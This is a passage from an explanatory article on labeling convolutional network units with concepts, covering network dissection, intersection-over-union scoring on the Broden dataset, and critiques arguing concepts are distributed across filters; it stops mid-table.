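# Labeling convolutional units with concepts, and the evidence that concepts are spread across filters

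## Units, concepts and what a label could mean

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes an image through a series of layers to produce an answer, such as the name of the object in the image. Each layer applies many small filters. Training sets the numbers inside the filters from examples, and nobody decides in advance what any one filter should respond to. Researchers have found that some filters in trained networks respond strongly to dogs, and others to wheels or stripes, and have given filters labels such as "dog unit" or "lamp detector". Two methods assign such labels automatically, using images in which people have outlined the objects. Network dissection gives a filter one concept, and compositional explanations give it a logical formula such as "dog OR horse". Other work has found that most concepts are easier to read from several filters together than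 from any one of them, so it is unclear how informative a single filter's label is.

### From an image to activation maps

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights. It slides across the grid, and at each position the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). For example, a filter with only two weights, −1 and +1, sliding along a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 5 and 5, gives the sums 0, 5 and 0. The high value occurs where dark meets light. Because the same weights apply at every position, the filter would give a high value for such an edge anywhere in the image.

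The grid of sums, one value per position, is the filter's activation map. Many networks then set every negative value in the map to zero. In a typical example from University of British Columbia lecture slides, a 5×5 filter on a 32×32 colour image has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and fits into 28 positions along each side, so it produces one 28×28 map. Six such filters produce six maps, which the next layer takes as input just as the first layer took the three colour grids.

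A unit is the output channel that one filter produces in a convolutional layer. Researchers also call it a "neuron", "channel" or "filter". For each image, a unit has a grid of activations rather than a single number.

The grid shrinks as the image moves through the network. For an input i cells wide, a filter k cells wide, a border of p zeros on each side and a step of s cells between positions, Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the output as

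o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

so that a step of two roughly halves the grid. Pooling layers have the same effect: they slide a window over each map and keep one summary value per position, usually the largest. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier on which researchers did much of the work on unit labels, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, list the grids: 55×55 at conv1, 27×27 at conv2, 13×13 from conv3 to conv5, and 6×6 after the last pooling layer, pool5. On an image about 224 pixels wide, one cell of a 13×13 grid stands for a square some 17 pixels on a side, and a unit there cannot trace the outline of anything much smaller.

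Each value in a late layer also depends on a larger part of the image, because it sums over cells that were themselves sums. In principle, a value at pool5 depends on a square 195 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of that square matters by covering small patches of an image, one at a time, and recording how much the activation changed. They found an effective width of about 72 pixels.

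### Concepts, masks and overlap

In this literature, a concept is a visual category with a human name, such as "dog", "wheel", "striped" or "red". A concept mask is the set of pixels in an image that annotators, or a program for colours, have marked as showing the concept. One pixel can belong to several masks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black pixel on a cat's left front leg, which counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

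To label units, a researcher runs a trained network, without changing it, on a probing dataset, which is a collection of images with concept masks. These need not be images the network was trained on. Bau and colleagues built one such dataset, Broden, with 1,197 concepts. A concept missing from the probing dataset cannot become a label, even if it would fit a unit well.

The researcher also makes a mask for the unit by scaling its coarse activation map up to the size of the image, picking a threshold, and keeping the pixels where the activation exceeds it. Some studies apply the threshold before scaling up. The usual measure of agreement between the unit mask M and the concept mask L is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one.

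IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

It is 1 when the masks coincide and 0 when they share nothing.

There are two ways to combine results from multiple images, and they can give different values. Suppose there are two images of 10 by 10 pixels. In image A, the unit mask has 8 pixels, the concept mask has 20, and 6 pixels lie in both, so the union has 8 + 20 − 6 = 22. In image B, the concept covers 10 pixels and the unit's activation doesn't exceed the threshold anywhere, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 10.

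| | Intersection | Union | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image A | 6 | 22 | 0.27 |
| Image B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pooled over both | 6 | 32 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the two images | | | 0.14 |

The pooled score adds up pixels before dividing, so each image is weighted by the size of its union. B supplies only 10 of the 32 pixels in the pooled union but counts for half of the mean of the per-image scores. If the concept in B shrank to a single pixel, the pooled score would rise to 6/23, or 0.26. If it filled the whole of B, the pooled score would fall to 6/122, or 0.05. The mean would stay at 0.14 in both cases. A pooled score can therefore stay high even when the unit misses the concept in many images, as long as the concept is small in them. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), a study of concepts across combinations of filters, found that even the best single filter for a concept scored exactly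 0 on many of the images that contained it.

The score also depends on which images are included. Adding an image C, in which the concept is absent and the unit mask has 8 pixels, lowers the pooled score to 6/40, or 0.15. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images that contain the concept, so their score would exclude image C and would not penalize a unit for responding to images without a dog.

### Two questions, and two answers

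Once every unit has a score for every concept, a researcher can ask which concept best describes a given unit, or which units carry a given concept. The following invented scores show that these are different questions.

| IoU | dog | cat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Unit 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The rows give unit 1 the label "dog" and unit 2 the label "cat", but in the "dog" column the best single unit is unit 2. Both labels are correct, yet someone who relied on them to find dogs would choose the wrong unit. The four numbers also don't measure how well the units would work together. If unit 1 covers dogs' heads and unit 2 covers the furry bodies of both dogs and cats, the two combined might outline a dog much better than either does alone.

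### What "unit 66 is a dog unit" may mean

Someone who says this may have any of four claims in mind:

- The unit responds to dogs.
- The unit responds only to dogs.
- The unit is enough, alone, to recognize dogs.
- The network uses the unit to recognize dogs.

A unit can respond to a concept without responding only to that concept. Fong and Vedaldi found that unit 66 in AlexNet's conv5 overlaps well with sheep, horses and cows, and seems to pick out the torsos of grazing animals. Anyone who tested it on sheep alone would have had good grounds to say that it responds to sheep, but would have been wrong to say that it responds only to sheep.

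Exclusiveness and sufficiency trade off, because both depend on the threshold. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, examined a unit in one of AlexNet's later, fully connected layers, where each unit has a single value per image instead of a grid. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, which made it a butterfly detector by the standards of earlier work. But the dataset contained 1,241 Monarch images, so a threshold set at the top 60 misses 95 percent of them, and the unit's activation was zero on 72 of them. Gale and colleagues report that when the threshold was lowered to the point that best balances hits against false alarms, over 99 percent of the images above it did not show Monarchs.

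That last figure partly reflects how rare monarchs were. They made up fewer than 0.2 percent of the 721,536 images, and when a category is that rare, even a modest error rate on everything else produces far more false hits than correct ones. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, report a much better result for unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper classifier. A simple threshold on that unit separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on airplanes and the success rate on everything else, so rarity does not affect it and guessing scores 50 percent. Converted to the same measure, the butterfly unit's figures give 91 percent, higher than the airplane unit's score. Much of the disagreement over whether to call such units "detectors"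 is therefore about which measure to use. Whether one unit is enough to recognize dogs depends on how many of the images show other things and how much false alarms matter.

Comparing activations with masks cannot settle whether the network uses a unit. A unit might track dogs closely while the later layers give its output almost no weight. The network might also rely on a unit that is nearly useless alone, as one term in a sum over many. Bau and colleagues ask whether a unit that activates on trees does so because of a spurious correlation or has a causal role. To find out, they set a unit's output to zero and check which images the network then misclassifies.

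### Local and distributed encoding

These claims draw on an older distinction between local and distributed representations. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation local when the network has one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element takes part in representing many entities. AlexNet's output layer is local by design, with one unit for each of 1,000 categories, but nothing in the design guarantees that the hidden layers are local.

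A set of elements can represent more things with patterns than with one element per thing. Four on-off elements can represent four things if each thing has its own element, and sixteen if every combination counts. But Hinton and colleagues also point out that it is hard to represent two concepts at once if they are alternative patterns over the same elements.

Fong and Vedaldi give a counting argument for expecting image classifiers to represent concepts as patterns across units. A layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. For example, conv5 of AlexNet has 256 units, while Broden alone lists 1,197 concepts. The argument depends on how many concepts the network needs. A network that sorts photographs into a few hundred categories may not need most of the concepts in a dictionary like Broden, in which case the shortage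 of units is less severe.

The 1986 definition has two parts, and a network can satisfy one without the other. Several units may together represent dogs while each responds only to dogs, or a single unit may respond to dogs, cars and text. For labeling purposes, an encoding is distributed when several units together represent a concept and none does so fully. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic.

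### Labeling units by eye

The first large attempt to name units relied on people. Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained on ImageNet to recognize 1,000 kinds of object, and the other was trained on the Places database to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network was trained without labels for the objects in the pictures.

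They first took pictures that the scene network classified correctly and removed one region at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the score least, until the classification failed. The remaining regions included the bed in 87 percent of bedrooms and the paintings in 81 percent of art galleries. This suggested that the network depended on objects, but did not link those objects to particular units.

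Workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the units. A worker saw the 60 images that most strongly activated one unit, cropped to the active region, and typed a word or phrase for their common theme. The worker then marked the images that did not fit the theme and placed it in one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and scenes. The share of images that fitted was the unit's precision. Around 60 percent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 percent. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and late layers had more for objects. The scene network had more object units than the network trained on object labels.

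At pool5, the ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs, and the scene network had 15 for buildings and 6 for lamps. "Lamp" is a fair label for all six lamp units, although each favoured a particular type of lamp and none covers lamps in general. Another 115 of the scene network's 256 units at that layer detected no object. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for telling one scene category from the rest. This fits the idea that training produces object units where they help with the task.

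Sixty images are a very small and the most favourable part of the roughly 200,000 that the group ran through the networks. High precision on these images is good evidence that a unit responds to lamps, but it doesn't show how many lamps the unit misses or what else activates it moderately. Small samples are a weakness of later work too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) finds many earlier evaluations of unit labels lacking, either because their samples are small or because their metrics fail basic sanity checks.

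Labeling units this way was also laborious. Every new network needed new workers, and because they typed whatever words they liked, Zhou and colleagues had to match the answers by hand to the categories of SUN, a database of fully outlined scenes, before counting them. They then used SUN's outlines to score how well the named units segmented their objects, partly with the Jaccard index, also called IoU. Outlines can also be used to choose a unit's name, which Bau and colleagues did in 2017 with network dissection. This method scores each unit against every concept in Broden and keeps the concept with the highest IoU.

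## Network dissection: scoring a unit against segmentation masks

Bau and colleagues treated each unit as a tool for outlining a concept, so that a program could score it without anyone looking at the images that activate it. They scored units one at a time, although they expected some concepts in a network's inner layers to be spread over several units and cited earlier studies in which a concept had matched a combination of units. They did this because they wanted to measure disentanglement, the extent to which a network separates concepts into units of their own. Two layers that are equally useful for recognizing images can get very different results if one keeps each concept in a single unit and the other spreads the same concepts over many. The method counts only concepts that have a matching unit, so a layer may contain concepts that are not counted.

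### Broden

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", from five existing collections. ADE supplied scenes with outlined objects and parts. Pascal-Context added more objects, and Pascal-Part added more parts. OpenSurfaces supplied materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures. For colours, they used a program that gives each pixel the most likely of eleven colour names.

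| Category | Source | Concepts | Average images per concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | ADE, Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Part | ADE, Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | Describable Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | Program | 11 | 59,250 |

The collections had different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym until each concept corresponded to an English word. They ignored 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They also dropped position words such as "left" and "top", so left and right legs share a label. They kept only labels with at least ten images.

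The table's rows add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version of the study, gives the total as 1,197. The totals probably differ because some words occur in two categories. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released assigns each label to a primary category, the one in which it covers the most.

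Most masks follow the outline of a thing, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, which limits the scores that units can reach on them. Suppose a unit responds to the road in every street scene and to nothing else. If the road fills a fifth of each picture, the unit's IoU with "street" is only 0.2, even though its responses perfectly separate street scenes from other images.

### From activations to a label

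To label a unit k, a researcher first passes every image x in Broden through the network and stores the unit's activation map, A_k(x). The researcher then chooses a threshold T_k so that

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

where a_k is the unit's activation at any position in any image. In other words, 0.5 percent of the unit's activations exceed the threshold. Broden has roughly 60,000 images, and a conv5 unit in AlexNet has 13 × 13 = 169 activations for each, so it has about 10 million activations in all and about 50,000 of them lie above the threshold. That is less than one position per image on average, but the high values tend to cluster. A train unit may exceed its threshold across large areas of a few pictures and nowhere in the rest. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit whose activations are large in general does not get a larger mask for that reason.

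Bau and colleagues then scale the activation map up to the size of the concept mask using bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between neighbouring values with weighted averages. They place each value at the centre of the image region it depends on. Zhou and colleagues point out in the journal version that if a unit is most sensitive to one side of that region, its mask will be a few pixels off. The unit mask M_k(x) consists of the pixels where the enlarged map is at least T_k.

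The score for concept c is the pooled IoU:

IoU_k,c = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where L_c(x) is the concept mask. The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c, because most of Broden's images have labels in some categories and not in others. An ADE photograph of a street has no texture labels, for example, even if a striped awning is in plain view. The following invented scores for a unit that responds to stripes show the effect of the rule, with images of 100 pixels each.

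| Image | Texture label | Unit mask | Intersection with "striped" | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Striped cloth | striped | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Dotted cloth | dotted | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Street with awning | none | 15 | left out | left out |

The score is 40/105, or 0.38. Including the street would lower it to 40/120, or 0.33, penalizing the unit for responding to real stripes that no annotator had marked. The dotted cloth counts because it has a texture label other than "striped". Network dissection therefore penalizes some responses to images without the concept, unlike Fong and Vedaldi's score.

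A unit counts as a detector for its best concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, since two masks of equal size pass it when they share about 8 percent of each mask's pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

A unit may pass the cut-off for several concepts, but only the highest-scoring one becomes its label. Bau and colleagues list unit 225 in one layer of GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, as a dog detector with an IoU of 0.152, and note that it also responds to horses. Unit 759 in the same layer is labeled "airplane" and responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

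Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors, which counts each detected concept once, so ten units that detect dogs add one to the total. When they replaced the units of AlexNet's conv5 with random mixtures of those units, the number fell by 80 percent, so single units match Broden's concepts better than random mixtures do.

The procedure is fast enough to repeat on many networks. The original code takes about 40 minutes for one AlexNet layer. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a later version from the same group, takes about 20 minutes for a small ResNet, a newer classifier. Its results differ slightly from the original's because it uses a faster method to enlarge the activation maps.

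### Why only the top 0.5 percent

The share of activations that the mask keeps affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues varied this share from 0.25 to 4 percent on AlexNet's conv5. They identified fewer objects with very small masks, while more units got generic labels such as colours and textures with large masks.

In one example, one unit is sensitive to paintings and another to horses. At the 0.5 percent setting, their labels reflect this difference. At looser settings, the best concept for both units is "brown". Both "horse" and "brown" fit the horse unit, because its strongest activations fall on horses and its moderate activations fall on brown things in general.

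Part of this effect is arithmetic. Suppose brown covers 10 percent of all the pixels in Broden. A mask that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels can't score above 0.005/0.10 = 0.05 for brown, even if every pixel in it is brown, while a mask that covers 4 percent can reach 0.4. A tighter threshold therefore favours concepts that cover less area. Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold to bring out what is specific about each unit. The resulting label describes the top 0.5 percent of the unit's activations and may not fit the rest.

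### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with raters on Mechanical Turk, using an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene categories of Places205. They compared the labels with descriptions that workers had written for the network's units in the earlier study. Raters first judged whether each human description was valid for its unit, and units with valid descriptions counted as interpretable. For these units only, raters then saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of those regions. Raters saw the phrases from people and from network dissection in random order, without knowing the source of each.

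| Layer | Interpretable units | Human label judged descriptive | Network dissection label judged descriptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The comparison somewhat favours the human labels, because it included a unit only if raters had already approved its human label. At conv5, 62 units did not pass this first round. Network dissection finds a best concept for those units too, and some may exceed the cut-off, but the raters did not check these automatic labels. If none of them fitted, the share of good automatic labels would be 54 percent for the whole layer instead of 71, and 22 percent for conv1.

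As in the earlier study, the raters saw only each unit's most active images, so their approval doesn't show that the unit responds to nothing else.

In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues break the results down by type of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 75 percent of the automatic labels for object units, compared with 90 percent of the human ones. For scene units, the automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones, at 86 percent to 81 percent. For texture units they did much worse, with raters accepting only 39 percent of the automatic labels and 96 percent of the human ones. But only 23 of the 194 units were texture units and 114 were object units, so the overall result for the layer mostly reflects objects.

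Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, which has too few simple colours and textures to describe most of the units there. Some disagreements between automatic and human labels in later layers are similar. In conv4 of the scene network, one unit was automatically labelled "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet's objects, a first-layer unit was labelled "sky" and people called it "blue". A first-layer filter covers too small a patch to tell the sky from a blue wall, so "blue" is surely the better description. The unit was labelled "sky" because blue patches in Broden's photographs often are sky, and the overlap score cannot distinguish the two.

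The journal version describes two limits of Broden's vocabulary. Some concepts are missing because they are hard to name, such as the corner of a room, and others are narrower than any label. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may match those legs perfectly but still get a low IoU with "chair", because the "chair" mask includes so much else, and so the unit may not count as a detector.

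### From colours to objects

Bau and colleagues applied the method to all five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. In both networks, colours and textures dominated conv1 and conv2, while more object and part detectors appeared at conv5. The human descriptions show the same progression. In the scene network, colour units fell from 36 of the 57 interpretable units at conv1 to 12 of 194 at conv5, while object units rose from 2 to 114.

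Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 as well. This is expected, since a value in a late layer depends on a larger part of the image. Most of the later comparisons use only the last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common.

### Comparing architectures

Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet first by number of unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The journal version adds DenseNet, which came between ResNet and VGG. An AlexNet with random weights came last. All these networks date from between 2012 and 2017, and the rankings may not hold for later designs.

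Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable units, but the evidence that depth is the cause is mixed. The 161-layer DenseNet ranked below the 152-layer ResNet, and the 22-layer GoogLeNet ranked below the 16-layer VGG. Training data can also change the order. The VGG trained on ImageNet had fewer unique detectors than any of the three GoogLeNets.

The number of units in the layer also matters. Zhou, Bau and Torralba's workshop paper *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* gives exact counts of object detectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and ResNet.

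| Network | Training data | Object detectors | Different objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

ResNet's last layer has 2,048 units, eight times as many as AlexNet's conv5. When trained on Places, it has almost ten times as many object detectors as conv5, but they cover only about twice as many different objects. The journal version notes that counting unique detectors may favour large networks, so it also reports the count divided by the number of units, and VGG ranks first on that measure. Zhou and colleagues still prefer the plain count because it reflects how many concepts a layer covers. Both measures are reasonable, but the claim that ResNet is the most interpretable of these networks depends on using the plain count.

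The table also shows that the ResNet trained on Places has about nine detectors for each object it detects, compared with two in AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues observe that detectors for the same object respond to different things, even within one network, much as the six lamp units did in the earlier study.

Across the objects detected in ResNet-152, the number of detectors for an object had a correlation of only 0.08 with their average IoU, so having more units did not mean a better match. How much the best units differed between networks depended on the object. In networks trained on the scene categories of Places365, the top dog unit had nearly the same IoU in ResNet (0.216), VGG (0.205) and GoogLeNet (0.203), while the top train unit scored 0.293 in ResNet and at most 0.145 in the other two.

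Bau and colleagues also tested how useful each network's last layer is for a new task by training a simple classifier on its activations to recognize 40 human actions. Networks with more kinds of object detector tended to do better. But the networks trained on human labels and those trained without them formed two separate clusters, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between those groups. The best features for actions came from the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which has fewer kinds of object detector than the ResNet trained on Places.

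### Scenes, objects and tasks without labels

Training on scenes generally produced more unique detectors than training on objects. AlexNet had detectors for 40 different objects when trained on Places and 21 when trained on ImageNet. Like the earlier study of the scene network, Bau and colleagues suggest that detecting objects helps a network recognize scenes because a scene contains several of them. The advantage was smaller in ResNet, which had fewer detectors in total when trained on Places (774) than when trained on ImageNet (858).

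The training data also affected which objects had the most units. In both networks trained on ImageNet, dogs had the most, which is not surprising because over a hundred of the dataset's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Among the networks trained on Places, water had the most units in AlexNet and airplanes had the most in ResNet.

Bau and colleagues also tested networks trained by self-supervision, which takes its training targets from the data instead of human labels. The ten tasks included adding colour to a grey picture, reassembling a scrambled one, and predicting the sounds that go with a video frame. All of the networks used AlexNet or a similar architecture. They had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and far fewer unique detectors than the networks trained on ImageNet or Places. The best-matched object in the sound network was a car, with an IoU of 0.063,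 and in the colouring network it was the sky, with an IoU of 0.048, barely above the cut-off.

From these results Bau and colleagues hypothesize that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. For example, detecting people and cars helps a network match pictures with sounds, while detecting textures may be enough for adding colour. They also mention that the colouring network has almost no colour detectors, but this is weak support because the network's input has no colour to detect and its task is to predict colour. Bau and colleagues tested the link to the task more directly in 2020 by switching units off.

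The journal version adds a network trained from random weights to write captions for photographs, and it developed many object detectors. Captions name objects but don't outline them or sort the pictures into fixed categories, so object units can arise from loose supervision. The self-supervised networks had few object detectors, but they were trained on the tasks in use in 2017, and later methods may give different results.

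### How labels change during training

In AlexNet trained on scenes, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, slightly more than one pass through the dataset. Bau and colleagues found no general tendency for conv5 units to become texture detectors before becoming object detectors. Individual units did change labels, though, including two followed by Zhou and colleagues that first matched "road" and later became detectors for cars and airplanes.

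Training the same network from different random weights gave similar numbers of detectors. Training without dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors.

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned trained networks on other data. When they moved an AlexNet from ImageNet to Places, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept and 117 changed. Two dog units became horse and cow units, and a white-dog unit became a waterfall unit. Of the 117 that changed, 47 still responded to similar shapes, 31 to similar textures and 18 to similar colours. Another 13 switched to a similar type of object, and only 8 showed no clear similarity.

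The unit that went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls was probably responding in part to whiteness or a flowing texture all along, which suggests that its first label was incomplete. "Dog" was still the best match on ImageNet, where dogs are common.

### Does a wider layer label more concepts?

If a layer has too few units to give each concept its own, adding units should raise the number of concepts with a detector. Bau and colleagues tested this by widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the fully connected layers that normally follow and connected the average of each unit's activation map directly to the scene categories. After training on Places365, the network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but it had many more detectors and many more unique detectors.

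The new network differs from the standard AlexNet in its later layers as well as its width, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of width. Its conv5 layer connects much more directly to the output, which might itself encourage units to match recognizable things. The journal version adds a variant in which conv2 to conv4 are also three times as wide. This variant was about half a point more accurate than the standard network and generally had more unique detectors in its convolutional layers.

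Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that scene classification may not benefit from more. A third possibility is that the wider layers represent additional concepts through several units at once. Network dissection would miss these because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, it does not identify groups of units that together represent one concept. This limitation also affects the result for the standard AlexNet trained on Places, which had detectors for 40 of Broden's 584 objects. The other 544 may be absent from conv5 or represented by combinations of units that the method never scored.

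## What an overlap score establishes

The exact value of network dissection's cut-off, 0.04, matters little for ranking networks but more for relying on a single unit's label, because a unit can pass the cut-off while most of its strongest activations fall on something other than the labeled concept.

### What a score of 0.04 requires

Suppose a unit mask covers a share u of all the pixels in the probing dataset, a concept covers a share c, and a share x lies in both. The union is then u + c − x, so

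IoU = x / (u + c − x)

Setting the IoU to a cut-off t and solving for x gives x = t(u + c) / (1 + t). Dividing by u gives the share of the unit mask that must lie on the concept:

x / u = t / (1 + t) × (1 + c / u)

Network dissection fixes u at 0.005. With t = 0.04, the requirement depends only on how much of the dataset the concept covers.

| Pixels the concept covers | Share of the unit mask that must lie on the concept | Share of the concept inside the unit mask | IoU of a random mask |
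| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5% | 23% | 0.0008 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 8% | 0.0025 |
| 2% | 19% | 5% | 0.0040 |
| 10% | 81% | 4% | 0.0048 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% | 0.0048 |

If a concept covers 0.5 percent of the pixels, a unit can pass with 92 percent of its mask outside the concept, but if the concept covers 10 percent, four-fifths of the mask must lie on it. No unit can pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5 percent, because even a mask entirely inside the concept has an IoU of only 0.005/c, where c is the fraction of pixels the concept covers. No unit can pass for a concept that covers less than 0.02 percent either, because the mask is then more than 25 times the concept's size, and the IoU stays below the 0.04 threshold even if the mask contains the whole concept.

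The last column gives the score of a mask whose pixels fall at random. For a concept that covers 2 percent of the pixels, the intersection is 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 and the union is 0.0249, so the IoU is about 0.004. The cut-off is ten times that, so a unit that passes is probably responding to the concept or to something that goes with it. This comparison overstates the margin, though, because the label is the best of about 1,200 scores, and because activations come in clumps, and a mask made of a few large patches can overlap some concept by chance more easily than scattered pixels can.

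These figures assume that the unit mask covers 0.5 percent of the scored pixels, but real coverage varies. Bau and colleagues set the activation threshold using all of Broden, but each score includes only the images with a label in the concept's category. Suppose that texture images make up a tenth of Broden and that half of a unit's mask falls on them. The mask then covers 2.5 percent of their pixels. A texture that covers 2 percent of those pixels would have to fill only 7 percent of the mask in those images, instead of 19 percent, to reach the same score.

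### Do too few units pass?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the results of network dissection are much weaker than they appear. He objects that Bau and colleagues never explain the cut-off, and that even the best units they show have an IoU of only about 0.30. He adds that in ResNet, a small fraction of the units pass the cut-off, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and up to 37 units match "airplane".

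His complaint about the cut-off is fair, especially for small concepts, but the best scores indicate closer matches than he suggests. He reads an IoU of 0.30 as a 30 percent match, but when two masks of equal size have that score, 46 percent of each mask lies within the other. The fixed size of the unit mask also limits the score. If a concept covers 2 percent of the pixels, a unit mask that covers 0.5 percent and lies entirely within the concept scores 0.25. Zhou and colleagues report bus and airplane units above 0.25 in ResNet and DenseNet.

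Freiesleben's claim that few units pass does not fit the published counts. Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted 774 object detectors in the last layer of the ResNet trained on Places, which is 38 percent of its units, excluding detectors for parts, scenes or textures. The share is 42 percent for the ResNet trained on ImageNet, 32 percent for AlexNet trained on Places, and 19 percent for AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Freiesleben may have been thinking of the number of distinct concepts rather than units, since the 774 detectors cover only 84 different objects.

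Those 84 are 14 percent of Broden's 584 objects, so his figure of a quarter is, if anything, too high for objects. The network dissection papers show the totals for all categories combined only in charts. A lack of units can't be the whole explanation, because the layer has more units than Broden has concepts. But some concepts could hardly have passed. In a set of 20,000 images, 0.02 percent of the pixels equals four whole images, and Broden includes concepts that appear in only ten. A small object in ten photographs falls below that limit, however well a unit responds to it.

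*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) later scored the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using the same 0.5 percent threshold and 1,105 concepts from ADE. The best concept for each unit had an average IoU of 0.059, a little above the 0.04 cut-off. For a concept that covers 2 percent of the pixels, an IoU of 0.059 means that 28 percent of the unit mask overlaps the concept. The average doesn't show how many units pass the cut-off. If no unit scored above 0.30, the average could be 0.059 with as few as 7 percent of units above 0.04.

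Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must activate on instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must affect what the network does with the concept. An overlap score is evidence only about the first condition. The 37 airplane units are evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit, but each of them may still respond to airplanes.

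### Comparing a label with a unit's activations

A low score might also reflect a poor choice of measure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare IoU with 17 other measures of how well a label fits a unit. Each measure scores the label by how well two vectors agree. The activation vector holds the unit's activation on every input in the probing dataset, where an input may be a whole image, a word in a text or a single pixel. The concept vector holds a 1 for every input that shows the concept and a 0 for every other input. (Elsewhere in this field, "concept vector" usually means a set of weights, one for each unit in a layer.)

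Network dissection is one case of this scheme. Its inputs are pixels, the top 0.5 percent of activations become 1 and the rest 0, and IoU measures the agreement. Human ratings of labels are another case. There, people supply the concept vector, but only for the images that activate the unit most. Oikarinen and colleagues fit the evaluations from 19 studies into the scheme. They also recommend choosing a label on one set of images and scoring it on another. Network dissection does both on Broden, so the IoU of the chosen label is probably a little too high.

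They illustrate the choice of measure with a unit that activates only on pets. The probing dataset has six images, of a dog, a cat, a second dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is all ones.

| Label | Active images that show the concept ("recall") | Images of the concept that activate the unit ("precision") | IoU |
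| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |

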